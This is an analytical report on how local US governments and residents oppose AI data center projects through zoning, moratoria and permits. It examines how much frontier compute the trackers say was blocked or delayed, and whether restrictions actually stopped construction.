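# Local Opposition to Data Centers and the Growth of Frontier AI Compute

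## How AI data centers get built and where a community can refuse

An AI data center is a building or campus filled with specialized chips that train and run AI models. Their computing power, usually called compute, is one of the main inputs to AI progress. Most of the largest sites are in the United States, where a developer normally needs permission from a city, township or county to build. Local governments have begun to withhold that permission. *Data Center Constructions in the United States* (Miklian, 2026) counts 603 local restrictions through October 2026, 534 of them adopted that year. These refusals may reduce the supply of compute, or only change where, when and at what cost companies build it. The effect depends on what a company does after a refusal, which depends on which permission it lost and how much it had already spent.

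### Why the sites are so large, and why people measure them in watts

To train a model, a developer feeds it huge quantities of data and repeatedly adjusts its internal parameters. Thousands of chips share the work and must constantly exchange results, so developers prefer to keep them on one site or on a few sites connected by very fast links. Serving a model (also called inference) means using the finished model to answer requests. A single request needs far fewer chips, and a company can spread serving over many places as long as answers don't arrive too slowly. Companies tended to build older data centers near their users. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) describes a shift from that dispersed pattern to concentrated clusters of AI facilities.

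*Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest in operation in November 2026, with a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts (MW). Anthropic uses the site. The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW in 2028. Since August 2024, the record for compute at a single site has doubled every seven months, and Epoch AI links larger sites to the training of more capable models.

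Poleg's *Frontier training power draw* puts the largest training run with a public estimate at a little over 100 MW as of August 2026, about twenty times the draw of GPT-3 in 2020. The true maximum may be higher, since developers publish little about their newest models, but a single run does not explain the size of a gigawatt campus. A campus can also hold several runs at once, along with experiments and serving, and developers presumably build large campuses partly because one land deal and one grid connection cover all of it.

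Companies rarely disclose how many chips a site holds. Electrical capacity is easier to find out, because it leaves traces in permits and in cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from IT power, the capacity that the chips, servers and networks need. Multiplying by 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies, or by 1.4 for others, gives the power of the whole facility with its cooling and other overheads. A gigawatt of IT power is therefore 1.2 to 1.4 GW for the whole site, and a figure that doesn't specify which it means can mislead by that much. The number of chips follows from

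chips = IT power ÷ (power of one chip × 1.74)

where the factor 1.74, taken from the specifications of one Nvidia system, covers the rest of the server and the network. With chips rated at 1,000 watts, a gigawatt of IT power runs about 575,000 of them.

To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts their performance into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that could do the same work. A site's power capacity is only a rough guide to its computing capacity. Epoch AI projects 1.7 million H100-equivalents on 1,925 MW for New Carlisle in 2028, but 3.7 million on 1,632 MW for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana. About 80 percent of the estimates of IT power fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Power capacity is the maximum a site can draw, and Epoch AI reports that average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of it.

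### The stages of a project

The table gives the usual order, but developers run several stages at once, and some secure power before zoning.

| Stage | Who decides | What residents can do |
|---|---|---|
| Site search | Developer, with state and local development officials | Request public records; press for limits on secrecy |
| Land option | Developer and landowner | Little, unless a city must annex the land |
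| Rezoning or special permit | Planning commission, then council or county board | Speak at hearings; seek a moratorium or referendum; sue |
| Power agreement | Utility, under state regulators and grid-operator rules | Object before the regulator; press a publicly owned utility |
| Air and water permits | Usually a state environmental agency | File objections; sue; press the governor |
| Financing | Lenders, investors, future tenant | Oppose tax breaks |
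| Equipment orders | Developer and suppliers | Nothing directly |
| Construction | Developer, with local building inspectors | Challenge earlier approvals in court |
| Connection to power | Utility and grid operator | Object to new lines or generators |
| Chip installation | Owner of the chips | Nothing directly |

**Search and land.** Developers commonly ask officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before discussing a project. Secrecy, or a shell company, can get a developer better terms on land and subsidies and let it play one location off against another, according to Uptime Institute's *Community backlash forces operators to rethink NDA use* (2026). Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) reports that the sociologist Eric Bonds and a colleague found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 projects in Virginia.

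The same article describes how this worked in Rapides Parish, Louisiana, where the developer Applied Digital is building a 300 MW first phase. State officials signed NDAs in December 2024, and the local development board signed in January 2026. The board approved the deal on April 23 at a public meeting with little discussion. The state announced the project in May, and residents confronted the company at a town hall in June, two months after the vote. Applied Digital's chief executive said the NDAs were mainly due to securities law, because a listed company's plans can be inside information. Yet a deal evidently doesn't require secrecy, since nearby West Feliciana Parish got a $10 billion data center without NDAs and put the documents online.

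During the talks, the developer usually takes an option on the land, paying for the right to buy it later at an agreed price. If the community refuses early, the developer loses the fee and some months. It can also hold options in several places at once, so there can be more proposals than data centers that get built.

**Zoning.** Residents have the most leverage at the zoning stage, if the law requires a vote. McElfish (2024) distinguishes three routes. A "by right" use fits the existing zoning, and staff approve it administratively. A special exception requires a hearing on the particular use. A rezoning changes the rules for the land and also requires a hearing. Large campuses typically need a rezoning, a special exception or some other discretionary approval. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that the notice and hearing rules give organized opponents time to act. Officials who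 break those rules give opponents grounds to sue.

State law determines how much power local governments have. Home rule gives them some general autonomy, while Dillon's Rule limits them to powers the state expressly grants. WKAR's *Michigan towns grappling with data centers get new planning guide* (2026) reports that Michigan lets towns regulate data centers but not ban them as a land use. West Virginia reduced local zoning power over data centers in 2025.

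Complaints at hearings are much the same from place to place. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, a survey from March 2026, found that 71 percent opposed an AI data center in their area, compared with 53 percent who opposed a nuclear plant. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April, half mentioned heavy use of resources, with water and energy at 18 percent each, and 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other uses, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI itself. Opponents also object to secrecy. In *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions, posts about community resistance and secrecy made up 34 percent of those against data centers.

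Officials who approve data centers often do so for the tax revenue, which sometimes covers a large share of a local budget, according to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026). In Matthews, North Carolina, a proposed project would have funded half the city's budget, but the developers withdrew it after the mayor told them they faced unanimous defeat. He told Levy (2026), in *Angry town halls nationwide find a new villain*, that messages from residents ran "999 to one against." Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed several council members who had supported a data center, according to Mural (2026) in *Harvard scholar*. Developers have sued Saline Township, Michigan, and Chatham County, North Carolina, to overturn zoning decisions.

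A council can also adopt a moratorium, a temporary legal freeze on new applications, permits or construction. Its wording affects which projects it covers. Birmingham, Alabama, paused applications for sites of 20 MW or more for 180 days, but only those filed after March 3, 2026, so two projects already in permitting stayed under the old rules. Miklian notes that a permit can lock in the rules in force on the day it is issued, so residents who learn of a project late may win a moratorium that doesn't apply to it.

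**Power and environmental permits.** To connect a data center, the utility must determine whether its lines and power plants can handle the new load and who pays for upgrades. Most local governments have no authority over that connection, according to the Great Plains Institute's *Aligning Data Centers with Sustainability Goals* (2026), though they and their residents can comment before state regulators. In June 2026 FERC, the federal energy regulator, ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. The law firm Linklaters notes that the orders impose no requirements on utilities outside those regions.

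A project with a power agreement can still lose its zoning vote. One developer told Levy that some firms, worried about losing the vote, are considering selling their sites as soon as they secure power.

Backup diesel generators and gas turbines need air permits, and discharging cooling water generally requires a water permit. State agencies often issue these permits under federally delegated authority, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Data Center Energy Infrastructure*. Residents can object during the permit process or bring a citizen suit under the Clean Air Act or Clean Water Act. They can also look for leverage outside the permit process, such as a project's need for water and sewer service. In April 2026, the utility authority in Ypsilanti, Michigan, halted new water and sewer service to data centers for a year. New York's governor paused state environmental permits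 for data centers of 50 MW or more for up to a year, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026).

**Money, machines and construction.** Epoch AI estimates the capital cost of an AI data center at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utility works. Few investors will commit that much to a site that might lose its zoning. After Oklahoma City blocked new applications with an emergency moratorium in April 2026, Foley & Lardner's *Data Center Development Series* advised clients to check a site's approvals at the start. Microsoft had already listed "community opposition" and "local moratoriums" among its operational risks in an October 2025 securities filing.

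Generators and substation equipment can take a long time to arrive, so developers order early and often build in phases. Even so, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Some start with behind-the-meter power, generated on the data center's own side of the utility meter, and connect fully to the grid later. Developers install chips building by building. New Carlisle grew from about 300,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 690,000 in March 2026. Once chips are being installed, a local refusal mostly threatens the phases that don't yet have permits.

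### Four ways a dispute can end

A project that meets opposition may go ahead as planned, or it may be cancelled, delayed, moved, or approved on costlier terms. Newspapers tend to report the last four outcomes as victories or defeats for residents, but these outcomes have very different effects on total compute.

If a developer cancels a campus with 1 GW of IT power due to open in January 2028, and nobody builds a replacement, the world has one gigawatt less for as long as the site would have run. If the campus instead opens nine months late, the result is a one-time loss of three quarters of a gigawatt-year. That delay still matters to a company racing its competitors, because the record for single-site compute would grow about 2.4-fold in the meantime if it kept doubling every seven months. A late site may recover a little of this by opening with newer chips.

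A move, or displacement, means that the refused capacity is built somewhere else. Total compute does not change if the substitute opens on the original date, and a substitute that opens nine months late causes the same loss as a nine-month delay. The distance can be very short. After Linn County, Iowa, adopted a strict data center ordinance, Google withdrew its proposal and sought to have the site annexed by the city of Palo, the Great Plains Institute reports. The county's records alone would show a withdrawal, so telling a move from a cancellation requires following the company as well as the site.

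Terms that raise a developer's costs include larger setbacks, quieter equipment, and payments for roads or a water study. The National Association of Counties' *Informational Primer and County Considerations* (2026) cites setbacks of 200 to 500 feet from homes and noise limits that are often 65 decibels at the property line. Paying residents directly would cost more. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), the median person who did not already support a local data center wanted a $10,000 tax rebate to change their mind, and 22 percent of the non-supporters would accept only payments above $1 million, if any. Paying $10,000 to every resident of a median-sized county would cost about $240 million, which is 0.6 percent of Epoch AI's $38 billion figure for the cost of a one-gigawatt data center. For a 100 MW site in the same county, the share would be over 6 percent.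 Higher costs reduce compute only where they make a company build less, which seems unlikely at 0.6 percent.

Even a true cancellation may not reduce total AI compute, because the total falls only when the scarcest input at the time, called the binding constraint, is lost. If chips are scarcest, the chips meant for the cancelled campus go into another building, and about two thirds of the planned investment still goes ahead. If powered sites with permits are scarcest, the chips wait or the company never orders them, and the refusal reduces the total by a gigawatt.

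Splitting compute across several sites can change what it is useful for, even if the total amount stays the same. Five 200 MW sites may serve users as well as a single 1 GW campus, but they are less suitable for training one very large model unless very fast links connect them.

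## How much capacity opposition has blocked or delayed

Most news stories about the scale of the opposition rely on one tracker, Data Center Watch, which adds up the announced dollar value of projects that residents have helped block or delay. According to the engineering consultancy Exponent (2025), 10a Labs, which does research for AI companies and other American tech firms, funds the tracker, and language models and human analysts compile the data. The tracker's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, covers about two years up to March 2025. Later totals come from its *Q2 2025 UPDATE*, *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* and *Q1 2026*, and from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026).

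| Period | Projects blocked or delayed | Announced value |
|---|---|---|
| About two years to March 2025 | 16 | $64 billion |
| Late March to June 2025 | 20 | $98 billion |
| All of 2025 | "dozens" | $152 billion or $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | at least 75 | about $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The count for the second quarter of 2026 came out in September, almost three months after the quarter ended. At that pace, the third-quarter count would come out around the end of the year.

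Data Center Watch gives both totals for 2025 on the same page. The second quarter accounts for more than 60 percent of either total, which leaves at most $58 billion for the other nine months. A few very large projects can cause swings of that size. The average affected project was worth $4.9 billion in spring 2025 and $1.5 billion a year later. The drop from $130 billion to $68 billion during 2026 is therefore weak evidence that opposition is fading, especially since the number of opposition groups stayed about the same. Rogelberg (2026), in *Data center hate is snowballing*, reports 833 groups at the end of March, and TechSpot reports 843 for the second quarter.

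The projects in the latest total made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking that quarter. The 66 percent that the tracker reported in spring 2025 was a share of only the projects that already faced protests. We can't tell from either percentage how many data centers got their permits without opposition.

### Blocked, delayed and proposed again

Only the first report publicly separates blocked projects ($18 billion) from delayed ones ($46 billion). Data Center Watch calls a project blocked when local authorities deny its permits or the developer withdraws it in response to opposition. A delayed project has missed its original timeline, but the developer is still seeking approval. If a company withdraws a project and then proposes something similar nearby, the new proposal counts as a separate project.

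This last rule has a large effect on the total. More than three quarters of the blocked $18 billion comes from one project, a $14 billion campus that the developer Tract planned in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar campus in the Buckeye area in August, this time with the mayor's support. DC Blox withdrew a $500 million proposal near Richmond, Virginia, and proposed a smaller building on the same site three months later. Without these two projects, the blocked total falls to $3.3 billion.

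The project count can also rise when a developer proposes a second site for the same data center. Provident Realty Advisors withdrew from Chesterton, Indiana, in June 2024 and met strong opposition in nearby Burns Harbor that summer. Data Center Watch lists Chesterton as blocked and Burns Harbor as delayed, though the developer may have wanted only one data center in the area.

The delayed projects vary even more. Over half of their value comes from the Digital Gateway in Prince William County, Virginia, a $24.7 billion development that was still in court in March 2025. The list also includes a data center in Santa Clara, California, that won approval on appeal after five months. It is listed at $79 million, which is the price the developer paid for the property and excludes construction costs.

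A project can also be counted as delayed in one period and as blocked in a later one. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) reports that Compass, one of the Digital Gateway's two developers, has since withdrawn a project in Prince William County. If a later total includes that withdrawal, the series counts some of the same dollars twice. The sum of the rows is therefore an upper limit at best.

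### From dollars to gigawatts

The amount of compute these dollars represent depends on what each price includes. If every price included the chips, as Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power does, the $68 billion from the second quarter of 2026 would correspond to 1.8 GW.

But a developer that plans to lease its buildings has little reason to include the tenant's chips in the price. Data Center Watch's first report lists $3 billion for a 300 MW campus in Powhatan County, Virginia, and $500 million for DC Blox's original 50 MW. Both come to $10 billion per gigawatt. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that Cloudburst's 1.2 GW campus in San Marcos, Texas, will cost more than $10 billion, a similar price per gigawatt. At $10 billion per gigawatt, $68 billion is 6.8 GW, nearly four times the figure with chips included. The $130 billion from the first quarter could be anything from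 3.4 GW to 13 GW, depending on whether the prices include chips.

The higher figures are probably more accurate for projects that fail at the zoning stage, because many of those developers don't have a tenant yet. Announcements by AI companies are more likely to include the cost of chips. The totals contain both kinds of project, so no single price per gigawatt will convert them correctly.

Sources can also differ on a project's capacity. Project Jupiter is an Oracle campus in New Mexico that has had trouble getting its on-site power approved. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) gives its capacity as 2.5 GW, while a report quoted in OK Energy Today's *Data center operators run into delays due to power demands and opposition* (2026) gives 1 GW, perhaps because that figure covers only part of the campus.

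Measuring capacity in gigawatts at least avoids the problem of prices. The climate news outlet Heatmap found that developers cancelled 25 American projects after local opposition in 2025, four times as many as the year before. Energy Central's *Local Pushback, Canceled Data Centers Surged in 2025* gives their combined capacity as 4.7 GW, and CRE Daily's *Data Center Cancellations Spike on Local Pushback* calls that figure a minimum.

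The 4.7 GW of cancelled projects equals more than half of the capacity the country added in 2025, which Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts at 8.5 GW. It equals 2 percent of the pipeline of projects not yet operating, which the brokerage Bernstein put at 226 GW for North America in December 2025. The first comparison overstates the loss because most of the cancelled projects would have opened after 2025. The comparison with the pipeline understates the loss if much of the pipeline was never going to be built.

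Bernstein also estimates that local opposition had left 32.4 GW of capacity "stranded" as of April 2026, up from 0.9 GW a year earlier, according to a Chinese-language summary of its research (Dillard, 2026, in *数据中心项目管道*, "Data center project pipeline"). That was 11 percent of the pipeline, which had tripled to 295 GW. Over the same twelve months, capacity under construction rose by 38 GW, from 21 GW to 59 GW, which is more than opposition stranded, even though opposition spread fastest in that year.

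Some of the jump in stranded capacity may reflect better tracking. Data Center Watch had counted $64 billion of affected projects by March 2025. Even if that sum includes chips, it represents at least 1.7 GW, nearly twice Bernstein's figure for the following month. The two trackers' figures are easier to reconcile by spring 2026. Data Center Watch's counts through March 2026 total at most $350 billion. If both trackers cover roughly the same projects, the average is about $11 billion per gigawatt, which again suggests that most of the project prices exclude chips.

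Bernstein's 32.4 GW is still a poor estimate of lost compute. It is nearly four times the capacity the United States added in 2025, and the companies behind 35 percent of the stranded projects have not been identified, so it's hard to judge whether those companies could have paid for the projects.

### The dispute over 2026

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate (2026) estimated that 30 to 50 percent of the world's data center capacity due that year was unlikely to open on time. The firm tracks 777 sites of more than 50 MW that developers have announced since 2024. At least 16 GW of their capacity was due in 2026, but only about 5 GW was under construction. The other 11 GW had only been announced, and a typical data center takes 12 to 18 months to build.

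Sightline's own headline in *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) was "half of 2026 pipeline may not materialize," which is the pessimistic end of the range. Even if half of the 16 GW planned for 2026 slipped, the 8 GW that opened would exceed the record set in 2025, when Sightline counted nearly 6 GW of openings, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026).

Sightline attributed only some of the delays to residents. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) lists power constraints, community opposition and shortages of grid equipment as the causes, without saying how much each one contributes. Sightline's analyst told the energy news site Latitude Media that delays were worst among smaller and newer developers. Sightline had found only nine outright cancellations.

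The estimate became more dramatic as news outlets repeated it. In April, Bloomberg used Sightline's figures for the United States, where about 5 GW of an expected 12 GW was under construction. Other outlets then reported that half of the year's data centers faced delay or cancellation. In June, Knuhtsen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis replied that such counts include speculative announcements as if they were firm plans. Over the previous six months, they had changed their forecast of North American capacity at the end of 2026 by about 1 percent for sites that hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) build for themselves, and by under 5 percent for leased sites.

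Some of the capacity expected in 2026 was never likely to open that year. One developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City, with 300 MW due in 2026, but satellite images showed no sign of work. APR Energy planned to open the first phase of a 400 MW campus in Texas in early 2026 while it was still looking for a customer. Cloudburst planned only 50 MW for 2026, yet some public estimates had its entire 1.2 GW opening that year. Removing this capacity from a forecast lowers the planned total but doesn't change how much gets built.

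SemiAnalysis has an interest in this dispute because it sells the forecasts it defends and advertises them throughout the article. A forecast that hardly changes can also be consistently wrong. But SemiAnalysis seems right that Sightline misses many data centers. Sightline's count of nearly 6 GW for the world in 2025 is well below Goldman Sachs' 8.5 GW for the United States alone. SemiAnalysis also says satellite images show that the two largest hyperscalers together had more than 5 GW under construction.

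The investment bank Jefferies reached a number closer to Sightline's. It found that construction had begun on only half of the American capacity planned for 2026, according to ServerNews' *В США начали строить лишь половину ЦОД* (2026), a Russian report from June. But Jefferies also started from developers' announcements, so SemiAnalysis' objection applies to its count too.

By autumn, the evidence on 2026 was mixed. Goldman Sachs counted 2.2 GW of American openings in the first quarter, about the same as an average quarter in 2025, and projected another 11.5 GW by the end of December, or almost 4 GW per quarter. The real estate firm CBRE had reported that North American capacity under construction fell by nearly 6 percent in late 2025, the first slowdown in six years, according to CIO Dive. By the middle of 2026 construction was at a record (Vincent 2026, *CBRE*), though local approvals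 had joined power and fiber connections as a constraint. In late September, *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles* (Martucci 2026) still described local opposition and shortages of labor and equipment as threats to projects backed by big tech companies.

A full count of the year's openings won't be possible until 2027. The evidence so far suggests that the headlines exaggerated the shortfall, as SemiAnalysis argues, and that many developers announced dates they could not meet, as Sightline argues.

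Neither result is much evidence about the effect of refusals in 2026. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction takes 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits, so most data centers that opened in 2026 received their permits in 2024 or early 2025, before the recent wave of restrictions. A campus that lost a rezoning vote in spring 2026 would normally have opened in 2028 or later. SemiAnalysis could therefore be right that its 2026 forecast needed almost no change, even if opposition has a large effect two years later.

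### What would have opened without opposition

A refused project reduces future capacity only if the developer would otherwise have built it. For much of the pipeline this is doubtful, since announcing a data center costs little. Grid operators also receive power requests for projects that may never be built. In April 2026 ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, had more than 410 GW of requests from large users, over 87 percent of them data centers, compared with a record Texas demand of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of the requests as "phantom" demand. Nationally, Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* gives roughly 600 GW of proposals whose developers are still looking for power and 183 GW with signed construction or electricity agreements.

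Goldman Sachs attributes part of the surplus to developers who apply in several regions at once. Suppose a company applies in four counties to build one 500 MW campus, and three refuse. A tracker may record 1.5 GW as blocked, even though the fourth county approves the full campus. The refusals would still matter if they forced the company to use a worse site or left it without one.

SemiAnalysis considers a project much more likely to go ahead once it has at least two of land, a source of power and permits. It argues that opposition mostly stops projects that have not reached this point. But a project with land and power may still need a rezoning, and blocking it would be a real loss of capacity. Data Center Watch's totals don't separate such projects from those that had only been announced.

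Even serious projects often run late. Goldman Sachs found that about 72 percent of data centers due within four quarters have historically opened on time, and that shortages of labor and supplies were the most common causes of delay. It expects about 60 percent of the capacity due within a year to arrive on schedule, and roughly 50 percent of that due within two years. A tracker that counts every late project with active opponents will include some that would have been late anyway.

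The loss of capacity at a given date could be estimated as

lost capacity = refused capacity × chance of opening by then without opposition × (1 − share built elsewhere by then)

For the second quarter of 2026, the refused or delayed capacity is between 1.8 GW and 6.8 GW. If the projects had a 50 percent chance of opening, as in Goldman's data, the loss would be 0.9 GW to 3.4 GW before any displacement. This range is only illustrative. Many of the projects were at an earlier stage than those in Goldman's data, so their chances were probably lower. But Goldman's percentage already includes some failures caused by opposition, so it understates the chance that a project would open without opposition. Some of the projects are also only delayed and will still open.

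A project's failure often has no single identifiable cause. The developer Natelli Investments withdrew a 250 MW project in Wake County, North Carolina, after protests and petitions, but Rogelberg reports that the company blamed changes to zoning rules that had delayed construction. If residents' complaints led to those changes, opposition caused the withdrawal indirectly, but the county might have changed its rules without the complaints. Data Center Watch acknowledges in its first report that blaming delays only on opposition "oversimplifies a complex landscape." One industry source told Utility Dive that plans usually fail on "power, permitting or labor, and sometimes all three."

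Construction problems can cause delays that look, from outside, much like those caused by local opposition. A data center that DataOne was building in New Jersey for the cloud company Nebius was supposed to reach 100 MW by the end of 2025, but had only about 25 MW running by mid-December. Knuhtsen and colleagues attribute the delay to late deliveries and the time needed to install and test equipment. If residents had been campaigning against the site, a tracker might well have counted the delay as caused by opposition.

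The totals also miss some of the effect of opposition. Three of the 16 projects in Data Center Watch's first report, including two of Amazon's, have no disclosed value, so the $64 billion total excludes them. Trackers also can't easily count sites that companies drop before making their plans public. SemiAnalysis says developers increasingly withdraw before a formal vote so that opponents elsewhere can't point to a public rejection. It also says hyperscalers give up many sites without any announcement. They usually move the project to another site.

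## Which projects local refusals stop

Miklian started from local restrictions and checked what happened to nearby projects, whereas Data Center Watch and Bernstein start from projects and identify which ones met opposition. Miklian matched 603 restrictions to an inventory of 2,191 data center projects and looked up which projects had started construction by October 2026. The inventory combines two public inventories, Server Country and Compute Atlas, with federal air-permit and facility records and Epoch AI's data. Several phases of one campus can count as a single project. The restrictions come from an updated version of the dataset that Bommarito compiled from about 4,400 local documents in *Moratorium Nation* (2026).

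### Why counts of moratoria differ

Published counts for 2026 range from about 100 to Miklian's 603, mostly because their dates and definitions differ. Bommarito counted 222 moratoria in 30 states in April. Most applied to data centers, but the total also included pauses on solar farms, wind turbines and battery storage. At the end of June, Chang (2026) reported more than 300 temporary and permanent restrictions on data centers since 2023 in *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans*. Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center* gives "over 100" local moratoria, a minimum that is consistent with the higher counts.

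Miklian's total goes back to January 2017 and includes restrictions other than moratoria. It also includes 55 restrictions that expired or that officials rescinded or replaced, so 548 remain in force.

The date of a count matters because the number grew so quickly. According to Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, local governments passed 173 moratoria in June 2026, compared with eight in June 2025, so a count that ended in May 2026 would miss all 173. The total of 603 is also provisional. The systematic search behind it ran from May to July 2026 and may miss later restrictions, and 234 of the records still need to be checked against their sources.

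The restrictions are in 445 counties, about 14 percent of the national total. They probably cover a much smaller share of the country's land, since the 445 include counties where only one township has a restriction.

### What a moratorium can do in law

A local government needs authority from its state to adopt a moratorium. Bommarito found 13 states with statutes that expressly allow one. Elsewhere, local governments usually rely on their general power to zone land or protect public health and safety, but courts don't always accept this as sufficient authority. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2001 that the power to adopt a zoning ordinance does not necessarily include the power to suspend one, according to Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction*.

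Virginia's courts have also rejected local moratoria. This matters for AI because Loudoun County, Virginia, is the largest data center market in the world. The county concluded that it could not lawfully pause all applications, so it took the slower route of ending by-right approval. New data centers there now need a special exception. West Virginia's 2025 law goes further and blocks local ordinances that limit large data center projects "in any way."

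Most moratoria are short. State law often caps them at one year, and Bommarito found that courts most commonly uphold pauses of six months to a year. Ypsilanti, Michigan, adopted a 60-day pause on data center permits in March 2026, and Eagan, Minnesota, adopted a one-year pause in February. Harvey County, Kansas, chose a pause that lasts until the end of 2028. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reports that most local governments want time to write development standards and are not trying to ban data centers outright. A short pause delays a project only if the developer needs an approval before it ends. For example, a six-month pause this year may not delay a developer that plans to request a rezoning next year.

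Long moratoria carry more legal risk. The US Constitution requires governments that take private property to compensate the owner, and a ban on building can sometimes count as a taking. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that courts must decide case by case whether a temporary moratorium is a taking. Columbia Law School notes that local governments can lower the risk by keeping moratoria short, exempting applications already on file and making exceptions for hardship.

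Such exemptions often protect the project that residents are fighting. Independence, Missouri, paused new data center applications but exempted an AI data center for Nebius that was already under review. Bommarito found no exemptions in 77 percent of the 348 moratorium texts he read, which came from all the sectors he covers. But a project that already has a permit may be safe even without an exemption.

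He also found that 59 percent of the texts did not define the use they restricted, and only about a fifth included the detailed findings that courts expect. In most states a council must impose a moratorium by ordinance, and a court can void one adopted by resolution. Many moratoria would therefore be vulnerable to a lawsuit, but a developer facing a six-month pause may find it quicker to wait than to sue.

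### When and where local governments act

Most counties with restrictions had no known project to stop. Miklian's inventory lists no data center project in 256 of the 445 counties. In another 147, a developer had announced a project by the month of the first restriction. The remaining 42 got their first project later, or the dates are unclear. Some of the 256 may have faced a proposal that never became public, since developers often negotiate under NDAs, but many councils evidently acted before anyone proposed a project.

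A project still makes a restriction more likely. Of the counties with a recorded project, 27 percent have adopted a restriction, compared with 10 percent of the others. Miklian followed 274 counties month by month before and after their first project announcement and compared them with 2,507 counties that had no recorded project. Over the whole period, an average of about 0.1 percent of counties adopted their first restriction each month. In the six months starting with an announcement, the monthly rate was 1.76 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase then fell to between 0.4 and 0.5 points.

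This is a large relative increase, but only 33 of the 274 counties adopted their first restriction in those six months. Most developers who announced a project in a new county did not face a formal restriction during the period of highest risk.

Miklian describes a "strong proximity spillover effect" between neighboring counties, but his regressions are less conclusive. In the three months after a county adopted a restriction, neighboring counties with the same opposition group adopted their own in 5 of 54 monthly observations. For counties that shared a group but not a border, the figure was 14 of 202. The national rate was about one in 900.

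Much of that difference could come from timing, because almost 90 percent of the restrictions date from 2026. Comparing counties within the same state and month, Miklian estimated that a neighbor's restriction raised the monthly rate by 5.8 points. That estimate rests on only five adoptions, and its 95 percent interval, from −1.2 to 12.7, includes zero.

A case from Iowa shows why the cause is hard to isolate. In July 2026, Iowa Public Radio reported that Linn County had paused new data center applications. Seven weeks later, Waterloo, in a different county, adopted its own pause. Waterloo's residents may have learned from Linn County, but they had also found out that their city had offered a developer land for one dollar and tax breaks.

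Journalists had reported on a project by the month of its announcement in 60 percent of counties with at least three local news outlets and in 40 percent of counties with fewer. In 15 counties, they gave the date of an upcoming hearing, vote or meeting, with a median of 12 days' notice, and residents took part in 11 of those counties. Miklian found citizen action in 22 of the 95 counties with coverage by the announcement month, compared with 9 of the 96 without.

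The coverage did not lead to noticeably more restrictions. Over the next five months, 11 of 82 counties with coverage adopted a restriction, as did 10 of 82 without it. News may help residents organize, or journalists may be more likely to cover a project once residents have organized. Neither explanation implies that a council with more reporters nearby will be stricter.

### Whether restrictions stop construction

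Miklian knew the county and month of announcement for 898 projects. He classed 110 as facing an early restriction, meaning some government in the county adopted one within six months of the announcement. He split these 110 by whether his sources recorded any opposition in the county before the restriction.

| Projects | Number | Started by October 2026 | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
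| No early restriction | 788 | 370 (47%) | comparison group |
| Early restriction, all | 110 | 18 (16%) | −7.9 points |
| Early restriction, opposition recorded first | 71 | 17 (24%) | −1.4 points |
| Early restriction, no opposition recorded first | 39 | 1 (3%) | −20.2 points |

The raw gap of 31 points is mostly due to the projects' age. Developers announced 86 of the 110 projects in 2026, which left them ten months at most to break ground. When Miklian compared projects announced in the same month and adjusted for their reported size, the gap fell to 7.9 points, with a 95 percent interval from −16.8 to 2.0, so the data are consistent with no effect.

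The adjusted gap is also small in absolute terms. If restrictions caused all of it, they prevented about nine of the 110 projects from starting by October 2026, or 18 if the gap is as large as the interval allows.

Miklian expected the largest gap where residents had organized before the vote, but found it where his sources recorded no earlier opposition. The two groups differed by 18.8 points (interval 6.7 to 31.1). He suggests that a permit application gives residents something concrete to organize against, but by then a moratorium that covers only new applications may not stop the project.

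That fits the legal rules and implies that a moratorium mostly stops projects whose developers have not yet applied for permits. But projects at that stage are also the most likely to fail for other reasons, and a vague proposal may never get built even if nobody protests, whatever the council does.

The records of opposition are unreliable as well. Language models checked 100 entries from one of the trackers Miklian used, comparing each entry with excerpts from its sources. They found full support for the named group in only seven entries and partial support in ten. Some of the 39 projects may have met opposition that no source recorded, and some of the 71 may have met none before the restriction.

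Developers cancelled 24 of the 110 projects with early restrictions, or 22 percent, compared with 9 percent of the others. Restrictions can't have caused all 24 cancellations, because ten came before the restriction. Another six came in the same month as the restriction, and the restriction clearly came first in only eight cases. A few of the earlier cancellations could still be due to local resistance, since a developer might withdraw because it expects to lose a vote.

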